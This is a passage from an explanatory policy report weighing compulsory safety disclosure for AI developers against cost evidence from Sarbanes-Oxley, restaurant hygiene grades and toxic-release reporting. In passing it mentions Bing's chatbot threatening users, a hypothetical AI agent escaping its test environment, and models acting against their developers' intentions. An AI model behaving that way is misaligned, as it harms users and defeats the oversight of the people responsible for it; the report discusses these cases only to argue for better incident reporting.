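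The bureau estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If five companies shared the work equally, each would spend 1,000 hours a year, or 250 hours a quarter, which is about half of one full-time job. If 15 companies shared it, each would spend about 333 hours a year. "One email" fairly describes the quarterly notification, but not the answers, which would have taken nearly all the time.

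The estimate still supports the authors' larger point. Half an employee per company is a small cost for regular reports on the most powerful models in the country, and any company that could train those models could easily afford it. But 5,000 hours was a forecast, made before the bureau had sent its first quarterly questions, and it counted only staff time, not the damage a leak of the answers could do. Because the rule never took effect, nobody could compare the forecast with what companies spent, so older disclosure laws offer better evidence of cost.

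The companies' comments suggest that the burden was tolerable but real. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked to report every six months instead of every three, to have more time to answer, and for the bureau to change some definitions and protect the information carefully. The request for more time suggests that Anthropic expected reporting to take more work than sending one email. OpenAI asked the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to limit what it could do with the answers. No leading developer that commented objected to compulsory reporting in principle. However, they had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, and a company may have reasons not to oppose a department that is about to regulate it.

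Business groups were less comfortable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) saw too little justification for quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, accepted in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that the information would help the government. But it objected that computing power is a poor measure of risk and that the requirements could heavily burden open-source projects, which do not always have a conventional owner.

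*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) answers the first complaint, that a threshold may cover extra companies. It argues that if a threshold decides who must file a report, the worst result of drawing it badly is some unintended paperwork. This does not address the opposite error, in which a dangerous model uses too little computing power to trigger the reporting requirement.

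### Whether a president could require it

The rule ended for reasons other than cost. Congress had never passed a law about reporting on AI models, so the bureau relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president obtain information needed to carry out the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The bureau argued that military equipment would increasingly include advanced AI, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and secure.

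Critics thought this stretched an emergency law too far. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group whose comment Bullock takes as representative, argued that the government should not use the Act outside emergencies for purposes with no direct link to defence production. Officials had previously used section 705 mainly for one-off surveys of particular industries, whereas the new reports would have continued indefinitely. Even George H. W. Bush, after signing a renewal of the Act in 1992, had worried that peacetime surveys would "intrude inappropriately" on people in business.

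Bullock replied that critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy but would struggle to show that it was illegal. The Act does not limit surveys to a single occasion, and Congress had widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include protecting critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. His reading is plausible, but no court ever ruled on it. By 2026, he and Winter were willing to set the legal question aside and defend reporting as a policy.

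In October 2024, Bullock expected the bureau to adopt an amended version soon, unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked Biden's order after taking office in January 2025, and the rule did not go ahead. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) had supported the reports but urged Congress to authorise them explicitly. That now looks like good advice. If capacity takes years to build, a reporting duty that a new president can cancel provides much less of it than Winter and Bullock's argument requires.

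### New powers invite use

Libertarians worry most that a government given tools to regulate AI may use them where they aren't needed. Winter and Bullock cannot rule this out, but they reply that collecting reports is very different from having the power to ban a model, and that elected politicians can supervise the agency. They also think it short-sighted to prevent bad regulation by keeping regulators ignorant, since ignorant regulators may well do more damage in an emergency.

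The Commerce rule gives the critics some support. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, while the rule was still a proposal. He suggested expanding it with broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers and a registry of large collections of chips. Each may be a good idea, but a company deciding whether to accept a small reporting duty could reasonably expect that duty to grow.

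Supervision by elected politicians is also less reassuring when those politicians abuse their power. Winter and Bullock discuss the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. They write that the government appeared to be misusing emergency and wartime powers to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. Because of such dangers, they do not recommend expanding emergency laws like the Defense Production Act. Reporting is much safer, but an administration with a grudge could still send one company endless questions with seven-day deadlines. This is a reason to limit the questions in law, even though a limit would give up some of the flexibility that Winter and Bullock value.

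### Disclosure may lead to regulation

Some opponents worry less about the agency's power than about what its reports will reveal. Dorsey & Whitney (2024), a law firm, told clients that the Commerce rule would not itself restrict AI development but would collect information that "could lead to further regulation". For a company, that prospect may matter much more than the paperwork. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a further rule would cost the industry 100 units, and that disclosure raises the chance of such a rule from 20 to 25 percent. That increase adds 5 units to the industry's expected costs, compared with 1 unit for the disclosure duty itself.

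Casper and colleagues accept that regulation can gradually expand in this way and harm the industry. They reply that reports do not themselves change the law, because policymakers would still have to read the evidence and decide that it justified doing more. They also find it hard to see why a democracy should need protection from information about the products it uses.

This is a good answer to the claim that disclosure automatically leads to heavy regulation. It also shows how disclosure can cost companies money and still benefit the public, if the reports reveal a real danger and Congress responds sensibly. The public loses only if the information leads to a bad rule. That could happen because incident reports record only failures, and a series of alarming but minor ones might persuade legislators to pass a foolish law. Publishing how often a system was used alongside how often it failed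 would reduce this risk but not remove it.

Bullock adds that companies might benefit from a better-informed government even if it regulates them. If rapid progress in AI leads to a surge of public demand for rules, he thinks companies may prefer a government that can respond competently and narrowly to one that has to improvise. This argument applies mainly to companies that expect strict rules anyway and so have a reason to want them well designed. A company that thinks it can avoid such rules altogether has little to gain from disclosure.

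### Waiting for evidence

People who fear AI may object from the other direction, that gathering information is a respectable way to do nothing. This is part of a wider dispute over "evidence-based policy". Like Newsom, members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 wanted more evidence, complaining of "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Casper and colleagues also quote seventeen researchers and technologists who think the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse.

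Casper and colleagues think such demands can be self-defeating, because the evidence will not appear unless somebody makes companies produce it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong, so other researchers could not learn from it. Lawyers also commonly warn companies against writing down the dangers of their products, in case the documents turn up in a lawsuit. A company that follows this advice will have little evidence to share even if it later wants to. A legal duty to document risks changes this incentive, especially if courts can compare developers' records.

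They therefore distinguish substantive rules from process regulation, which governs how developers work, for instance by making them assess and document risks. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to require the label sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of models, risk assessments and incident reports. In February 2025, they judged that the United States had only one of these, a government AI institute, and gave the country partial credit for two others that were still proposals.

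So far this supports Winter and Bullock. But Casper and colleagues also recount how industries used calls for more research to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because scientists already had strong evidence that smoking kills, while much of the evidence about extreme AI risks does not yet exist. This history is still a warning for a strategy that postpones substantive rules until governments clearly need them.

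Reports that find no serious problems could lead a government to wait longer. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite that record as one reason engineers neglected warnings before the tenth. After several years of quarterly reports without serious problems, a government could likewise conclude that it had nothing to fear.

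Winter and Bullock do not specify how much evidence would be enough to stop waiting. Their closest answer is the "if-then commitment", a rule that legislators pass in advance but that takes effect only if a stated condition occurs. For example, a law could require independent testing once any developer reports that its model substantially helps someone build a biological weapon. Legislators would have to agree on the condition beforehand, which is difficult when nobody knows what the dangers will look like, and a developer might avoid the test that would trigger the rule. But the reports would have a definite consequence, and a later Congress could not keep waiting simply by asking for more evidence.

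## What earlier disclosure laws cost and achieved

Unlike the Commerce Department's AI reporting rule, several older disclosure laws have been in force long enough for researchers to study what they cost and achieved. Economists and government auditors have measured the cost of one part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts, for two decades. Other researchers have debated for nearly as long whether hygiene grades for Los Angeles restaurants reduced hospital admissions.

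### The $91,000 estimate

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and detect errors and fraud in its accounts. Section 404(a) requires managers to state in the annual report whether these controls work, and section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to check the managers' assessment. An AI developer's report on its own safeguards resembles the 404(a) statement, and an independent audit of that report would resemble the 404(b) check.

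In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, forecast that section 404(a) would cost companies $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 each. It had already raised its estimate of the work involved to an average of 383 hours, after companies complained that the original was far too low. The SEC admitted that it had "limited data".

The first year cost large companies far more than the SEC's figure of $91,000. Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 companies and found an average cost of $4.36 million, as eWeek reported. That is almost 48 times the SEC's figure, which critics have cited ever since as proof that regulators do not understand what their rules cost.

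*About That $91,000*, by the law professor Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, explains why the comparison is unfair. The SEC produced the $91,000 estimate to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act, which makes agencies estimate the hours people will spend supplying information. It multiplied hours by wages and left out travel, software and equipment. It also left out the auditor's work, because Congress had imposed that requirement directly, and the cost of having good controls in the first place, because the SEC believed a 1977 law already required them.

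Some of the gap remains after these corrections. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* divides the $4.36 million into $1.34 million of internal costs, $1.72 million of other external costs and $1.30 million of auditor fees. The internal costs alone are nearly 15 times the SEC's figure. But the surveyed companies had average revenues of $5 billion, so they were much larger than the typical company in the SEC's average. Some were probably also paying for controls they should have had already.

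For small companies, the forecast may have been about right. *Attempting to Answer the $91,000 Question* (2008) reports a study of only 29 companies by Lord & Benoit, a consultancy that helps small companies comply with the law. The study found an average first-year cost of $78,474, including $53,724 for the managers' own assessment.

| Source | Average per company | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
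| SEC forecast, 2003 | $91,000 | Staff time for the managers' assessment, all public companies |
| FEI, companies' own forecast | $3.14 million | Total first-year cost, 217 companies |
| FEI, measured | $4.36 million | Total first-year cost, the same 217 companies |
| Lord & Benoit, measured | $78,474 | Total first-year cost, 29 small companies |
| FEI, measured for 2007 | $1.7 million | Total annual cost, a later survey |

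The companies' forecast is perhaps the most instructive number in the table. They knew their accounts far better than the SEC did and had no reason to understate the law's cost, yet they spent 39 percent more than they expected.

Costs later fell. The SEC said a set of reforms in 2007 responded to the general view that compliance had cost more than expected. FEI's average for that year was $1.7 million, although its later survey may have covered a different mix of companies. According to the *FEI Survey*, companies still needed an average of 11,100 internal hours in 2007, about 29 times the SEC's estimate of 383.

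Complying with a requirement can also take more work over time even if its text doesn't change. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), a member of one company's audit committee recalled that the company's auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. The company's audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the board that oversees auditors, but board officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007. Both could be right if the board's inspectors gradually demanded more documents under the same standard. However, this was one company, and audit fees in GAO's sample stayed roughly flat from 2019 to 2023.

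### Large companies pay more, small ones feel it more

Much of the cost of section 404 is fixed, so it rises much more slowly than a company's revenue. GAO cites a 2023 survey in which companies with revenues of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance, while those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million.

An older comparison is more dramatic but less reliable. In 2006, Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported a GAO finding that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for the largest. But the smallest companies did not yet have to comply with section 404, so their higher fees must have had other causes.

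GAO's 2025 review comes closer to isolating the cost of the auditor's check. Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the check in 2010 and gave young companies up to five years' relief in 2012. GAO followed 98 companies that lost their exemption and found that their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it. Fees rose by another $47,000 the year after. The increase slowed but fees did not fall back, which suggests that most of the extra cost was not for one-time setup.

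The benefit to investors is less clear. In FEI's first-year survey, 55 percent of companies thought section 404 gave outsiders more confidence in financial reports, but 94 percent said it cost more than it was worth. The second figure should carry somewhat less weight because companies pay the costs directly, while investors receive much of the benefit. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* describes two studies of the law's effect on share prices, which reached opposite conclusions.

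The auditor's check also misses many problems. GAO cites a study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned early about the controls at 34 percent of them and given a favourable opinion of the controls at the other 66 percent. This is a reason for caution about relying on independent audits to make AI developers' reports trustworthy.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

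Health inspectors had scored restaurants in Los Angeles County for years before the county made the results prominent. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade in the window, starting in January 1998. Because the inspections already existed, the new rule came close to testing the effect of disclosure alone.

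Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection records, confidential tax data and hospital admissions to measure the effects of restaurant hygiene grades. They estimated that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Restaurants' revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the grades were introduced, but afterward an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent.

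The hospital figure mattered most, because scores can rise when inspectors become more generous. To estimate it, Jin and Leslie used two comparisons, with the rest of California and with digestive illnesses unrelated to food. In simplified form:

effect = (change in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California, for foodborne illness) − (the same difference for other digestive illness)

In 1998, hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. After allowing for any general change in hospital use, the method treats this gap as the effect of restaurant hygiene grades. This is valid only if foodborne illness would have followed the same trend in both places without the grades.

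*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that earlier research had wrongly credited Los Angeles's restaurant grades with a fall in illness. Decades of additional records showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state, including Los Angeles, a few years before the grades were introduced. Most of it apparently came from one large egg ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell sharply across Southern California, while the north had largely escaped it. In Orange County, which had no grades, the reported salmonella rate fell by 41 percent in 1998, twice the fall in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original model to Southern California without Los Angeles, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, they found practically the same "effect".

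Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it was insignificant compared with the rest of southern California, but suggested that the benefits of the grades might have spread there. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, the decline began in 1994, and the supposed effect appeared everywhere in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors had time to grade most restaurants.

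Ho and colleagues have the stronger case, so the 20 percent figure should no longer count as evidence for disclosure. The grades may still have had a modest health benefit. Los Angeles had only about 213 salmonella admissions a year in the late 1990s, so ordinary variation could hide such an effect. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and scores. Diners seem to have paid attention to the grades, but part of the rise in scores may reflect leniency. The Transparency Policy Project at Harvard reports some evidence that inspectors became less strict over time and that San Diego's grades were inflated.

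By 2019 nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide had adopted restaurant grades, and the 20 percent figure had come up in 61 percent of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. New York City allocated $3.2 million to its scheme, which increased its food safety budget by roughly 19 percent. Estimates of the burden on companies leave out this public spending.

### Factory emissions

The Toxics Release Inventory raises a similar problem on a national scale. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Factories above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for every site. The law does not limit the releases, but reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in about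 a decade, and supporters of disclosure have cited the decline ever since.

Some of the reported decline may not have been real. Factories often estimate their releases rather than measure them, so a new formula can lower the reported total without changing actual releases. A factory can also switch to a chemical that is not on the list. Disclosure did not necessarily cause the real reductions either, because Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and the agency was running a voluntary programme to cut some of the same chemicals. The inventory covered the whole country at once, so researchers lack even the imperfect comparison that Los Angeles offers.

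Some companies' reactions are the best evidence that the reports themselves mattered. Monsanto, for example, promised in 1988 to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent, just before the first figures became public. Still, a company that calculates its own results can improve them by changing the calculation, and an AI developer that designs its own safety tests could do the same.

### Four days to report a cyberattack

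The SEC's 2023 rule on cyber incidents is the nearest equivalent to a duty to report AI incidents. A public company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. It must also describe each year how it manages cyber risks and how its board oversees them. Some businesses objected that disclosing an incident so quickly could help attackers before the company had repaired the damage. The rule allows a delay if the attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

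In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) judge that the rule, together with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked". They write that reports now arrive sooner and are easier to compare, and that companies adapted easily because earlier SEC guidance had prepared them. They want a similar rule for AI, and their general impression is much weaker evidence than the cost surveys or the hospital records. If earlier guidance did make the rule easier to adapt to, AI developers may find a new duty harder because they have had less practice.

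The definition of "material" would also need to change. Each company decides whether an incident is material, judging from an investor's point of view. If an AI agent escaped its test environment but did no damage, safety researchers might want to know immediately, while shareholders might hardly care. Strauss and colleagues examined 7,856 event reports about AI that companies filed with the SEC between November 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals and financial results. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private companies at the time of writing, did not have to file such reports.

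### When disclosure changes conduct

*Disclosure Dilemmas*, Mary Graham's 2023 essay on AI, describes several ways a disclosure policy can fail. People may not understand the information. They may have no real alternative, or too little time or interest to look for one. Even if they change their behaviour, the company may be unable or unwilling to reduce the risk. Disclosure therefore changes a company's conduct only if somebody can understand it and act on it, and the company then notices and responds.

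Restaurant grades suit this process unusually well. A diner understands a letter in the window and can walk to the place next door, and the owner soon sees the effect on sales. The way scores are presented also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting official hygiene scores on Yelp in San Francisco reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

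Researchers and some officials can follow an AI developer's safety framework or model report, but most users cannot tell whether the tests would have caught a serious danger. Companies are also hard to rank when they use different tests. A letter grade would be simpler, but nobody yet knows how to award one reliably.

Acting on the information is harder still. A business customer can switch to another developer if it dislikes what it reads. Avoiding a dirty restaurant protects a diner, but a person who avoids a dangerous AI model is still exposed to what others do with it. If a developer uses a model only internally, there are no customers to leave. Investors, insurers and employees have some influence. Governments could have much more, but an official who reads an alarming report can do little without the legal power to intervene.

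Developers would notice a reaction, since there are only a few of them and they follow regulators and the press closely, but they might not be able to respond well. A developer may not know how to remove a dangerous ability from a model the way a restaurant owner knows how to clean a kitchen, and may find it easier to choose gentler tests or write vaguer reports. Ho and colleagues mention a study which concluded that report cards for heart surgery left society worse off because they affected which patients hospitals selected.

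On this evidence, publishing safety documents will probably do little by itself to make AI companies more careful. The no-regrets argument can still hold, because it depends mainly on whether the information helps governments choose later policies, and a few expert readers may be enough for that. For example, GAO could estimate the cost of the auditor's check partly because the SEC holds data on companies' audit fees, and Congress now has GAO's findings as it considers further exemptions.

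Disclosure laws can take a long time to become useful. Graham notes that the financial reporting laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first standardise reports and left out railroads and banks. Felix Frankfurter, an adviser to President Roosevelt, called the requirement "a modest first installment". Accountants, auditors and rating agencies gradually built their work around the reports, and Congress strengthened the rules after successive crises. This slow development is a reason to start early with AI, but if dangerous systems arrive within a few years, disclosure rules may not have matured in time.

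### Forecasts of a low cost

Experience with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives two reasons to doubt a forecast that an AI disclosure duty will be cheap. An estimate of paperwork may leave out most of the work, such as hiring consultants, buying software and collecting evidence for each statement. Companies that must comply may also underestimate the cost, so a developer's assurance that it can easily comply is not conclusive.

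For the largest developers, though, the forecast could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. Suppose the Commerce Department's forecast of 5,000 hours a year were too low by a factor of 29, as the SEC's forecast of 383 hours was when compared with what FEI's companies reported for 2007. The total would be 145,000 hours a year, or 29,000 hours for each of five companies, which is about 15 full-time jobs. Companies that spend billions of dollars on computing power could easily afford that many staff, but a start-up with 40 employees could not.

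Like the department's forecast, this calculation covers only the companies' labour, not the government's cost of reading the answers or the cost of an independent audit if legislators add one later. In FEI's first-year survey, auditor fees made up 30 percent of the total, and the SEC had left them out of its forecast.

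## Anthropic's 2025 proposal and the record of voluntary disclosure

A developer that already writes safety documents would pay much less to comply with a disclosure duty than one starting from nothing. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a transparency law for the largest developers. It argued that the law would add little work for the leading companies, since they already did most of what it would require, and would stop them from withdrawing their disclosures later. Axios called transparency "a light-touch way to approach policy", at a time when the Trump administration had no interest in strict rules.

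### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* is two pages long and would apply only to companies above thresholds of size and spending. Before releasing a model, each company would have to write and follow a "secure development framework", Anthropic's term for a safety framework, that explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Anthropic limits these risks to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and to significant harm from models that act on their own against the intentions of their developers and users. This definition leaves out the deliberate use of a model for a cyberattack, which SB 1047 would have covered.

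The company would also have to name an officer responsible for the framework, explain how it may change the text, and keep old versions for five years. It could choose its own tests and safeguards. Anthropic thinks testing methods go out of date within months, so rigid government standards would do more harm than good.

Companies would publish their frameworks on their own websites. With each new model, or major new capability added to an old one, they would also publish a system card summarising the tests, results and safeguards that the framework required. They could redact trade secrets, other confidential business information, and anything that would seriously endanger public safety or the model's security if published. They would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction, so readers could at least see where something was missing, but nobody would verify the reasons.

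Each company would publicly certify that it complied with its framework, and the law would forbid intentionally false or materially misleading statements about that compliance. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but the company would first have 30 days to correct them.

Anthropic also relies on the ban on false statements to protect whistleblowers. Once lying about compliance is illegal, existing laws that protect employees who report lawbreaking would cover those who report such lies. Winter and Bullock want broader protection that applies even when no law has been broken. Under Anthropic's proposal, if a company honestly followed a weak framework, an employee who objected would have to rely on the company's own policy against retaliation, which the framework would have to describe.

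Anthropic's proposal does not require incident reports, independent audits or confidential reports to the government. A company would have to publish a system card only when it deployed a model, so a model used only internally might never get one.

### How many companies already comply

Anthropic said that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted similar approaches. This is right for safety frameworks, since all four were among the twelve companies whose published frameworks METR counted in December 2025. But twenty companies had promised to publish one, sixteen of them at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, so eight had not kept their promise.

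The published frameworks also differed in substance. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Seven promised tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities. According to METR's summary, Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks but not models acting against their developers' intentions. Meta would have had to address that last risk in its framework to comply with Anthropic's proposal.

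The best evidence on system cards comes from an annual survey of developers of foundation models (general-purpose AI models). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 covered the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 covered the model itself and its risks, and 36 covered what happens after release. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores.

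The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

Many of the indicators, such as those on water consumption and the pay of people who label data, have nothing to do with Anthropic's proposal. The following results are more relevant.

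| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
| Outside parties hired to assess risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published when the model was released | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |

The four companies that published risk tests on time were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google was not among them, although Anthropic had cited Google DeepMind as already following similar practices. A duty to publish a system card on release would therefore have required a real change from at least one leading developer.

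Wan and colleagues explain why companies publish much more about their models' capabilities than about the risks. Good capability results help sell a model, while a report on its dangers could help someone sue the company. A company that volunteers this information takes a legal risk that a silent competitor avoids. A law requiring both to disclose it would remove that disadvantage.

The index also gives a rough idea of the work involved. Seven companies prepared reports on all 100 indicators. They had four weeks, with up to two more on request. One company that declined said its team was too busy. The seven reports suggest that writing down what a company already knows is manageable, but nobody counted the hours, and the deadline did not include time for running new tests.

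### Whether companies have become less open

Anthropic also claims that companies might stop disclosing if no law requires them to continue. The index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to under 41 in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents this as a decline in openness. The fall is a poor measure of how much companies reduced their disclosure, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones, and made several of the others stricter.

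The set of companies had changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index for the first time, with scores between 14 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the 17-point drop.

Scores also depend on whether a company cooperates. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from facts that companies first disclosed in reports they wrote for the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 74 percent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30 percent did in 2025. Anthropic submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025. The researchers had asked for the 2025 reports in late April, about ten weeks before Anthropic proposed making disclosure compulsory.

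Individual cases are better evidence of backsliding than the average score. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model but did not do so in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

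These cases are from 2025, and newer scores are hard to find. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reported in April that Stanford's broader AI Index for 2026 still used the 2025 figures. Those figures cover the models that companies considered their flagships in May 2025, several generations ago.

### Promises to the White House

Another test of voluntary disclosure is the set of eight commitments on safety, security and public trust that fifteen AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Apple joined in July 2024. The government created no means of checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

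In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

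The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft. Their average was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 percent, but the individual scores average 17.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

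A company could score zero on a commitment it had kept, because only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. It could, for example, have guarded its weights well without telling anyone how. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that make neither received full marks. The study is therefore better evidence of what outsiders could verify than of how companies behaved. Most of the companies had signed at least 15 months earlier, and the public still had no evidence for nearly half of what they had promised.

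Vague wording made this worse. The two researchers who scored each item initially agreed only 75.6 percent of the time. They had to decide, for example, what it means to "empower" a trust and safety team. A law with similar language would leave companies just as free to interpret it. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments, followed by a public report, perhaps six months later, on what each company has done.

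Some evidence suggests that companies give better answers when asked clearer questions, and some of their earlier silence may have come from the lack of a specific request. In the 2025 transparency index, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights, some for the first time because the researchers asked. The two studies cover different companies, so this may not be an industry-wide improvement. But Anthropic and Google both answered this question, even though they had cited security as a reason for silence on other matters. Wan and colleagues think the level of detail they asked for does little or no harm to security.

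### Longer frameworks, weaker promises

Companies still have safety frameworks, but several have weakened the promises in them. In December 2025, METR counted Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that all four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified dangers. Some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. METR had described version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic made its change in version 3.0.

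The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of its seven reviewers share those concerns. Anthropic came first with only a C+. Mistral, a French developer that received an F, complained that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. A different panel might well have graded more generously. The evidence of changes to the pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' opinions, since anyone can compare the old and new texts.

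Anthropic's proposal would not have prevented these changes. It would require a company to publish its current framework and explain its process for modifying it, but it sets no minimum for what the company must promise. A company could therefore replace a firm pledge with a conditional one, though it could not abandon its framework altogether. Publication was still useful because it let the institute notice the change and object. Making the pledges themselves last would require a substantive rule.

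The institute also found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Meta's now included provisions on loss of control, which METR had not listed among the framework's subjects six months earlier. The timing suggests that the laws had some effect, although the companies also had more powerful models to write about. The new frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes the decisions. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai still had no published framework.

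### The dilemma

A law that requires only what companies already publish costs them very little but gives the public no new information. Requiring more would produce information but also cost more. Anthropic seems to avoid this choice by arguing that the duty is cheap because companies already comply and valuable because they might stop. But these two claims are never true of the same company at the same time. The duty is cheap and adds little as long as a company would publish anyway. It becomes valuable once the company would rather stop, but the company must then pay for documents it no longer wants to write.

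Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing the documents costs a company 2 units a year and that they are worth 20 to the public. Making them compulsory adds 0.5 units for lawyers and certification. For a company that would have published anyway, the duty loses 0.5. For one that would have stopped, it costs 2.5 but preserves 20, a gain of 17.5. If *q* is the chance that the company would have stopped, then:

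expected net value = 17.5*q* − 0.5(1 − *q*) = 18*q* − 0.5

The duty is worth having if *q*, the chance that a company stops disclosing, is above about 3 percent. Nine companies appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 transparency indexes. All nine prepared their own reports in 2024, but two of them (22 percent), Anthropic and Mistral, did not in 2025. That rate is probably higher than *q*, because a company will skip a researcher's questionnaire more readily than its own system card. But it is about seven times the threshold, so *q* could be much lower than 22 percent and the duty would still be worth having.

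The duty can therefore be worthwhile even if it costs developers something. The largest developers could easily afford the full cost of the documents, so the low-regret case depends more on their size than on what they already disclose. The gaps in their current disclosures help the case, because they show that the duty would give the public new information.

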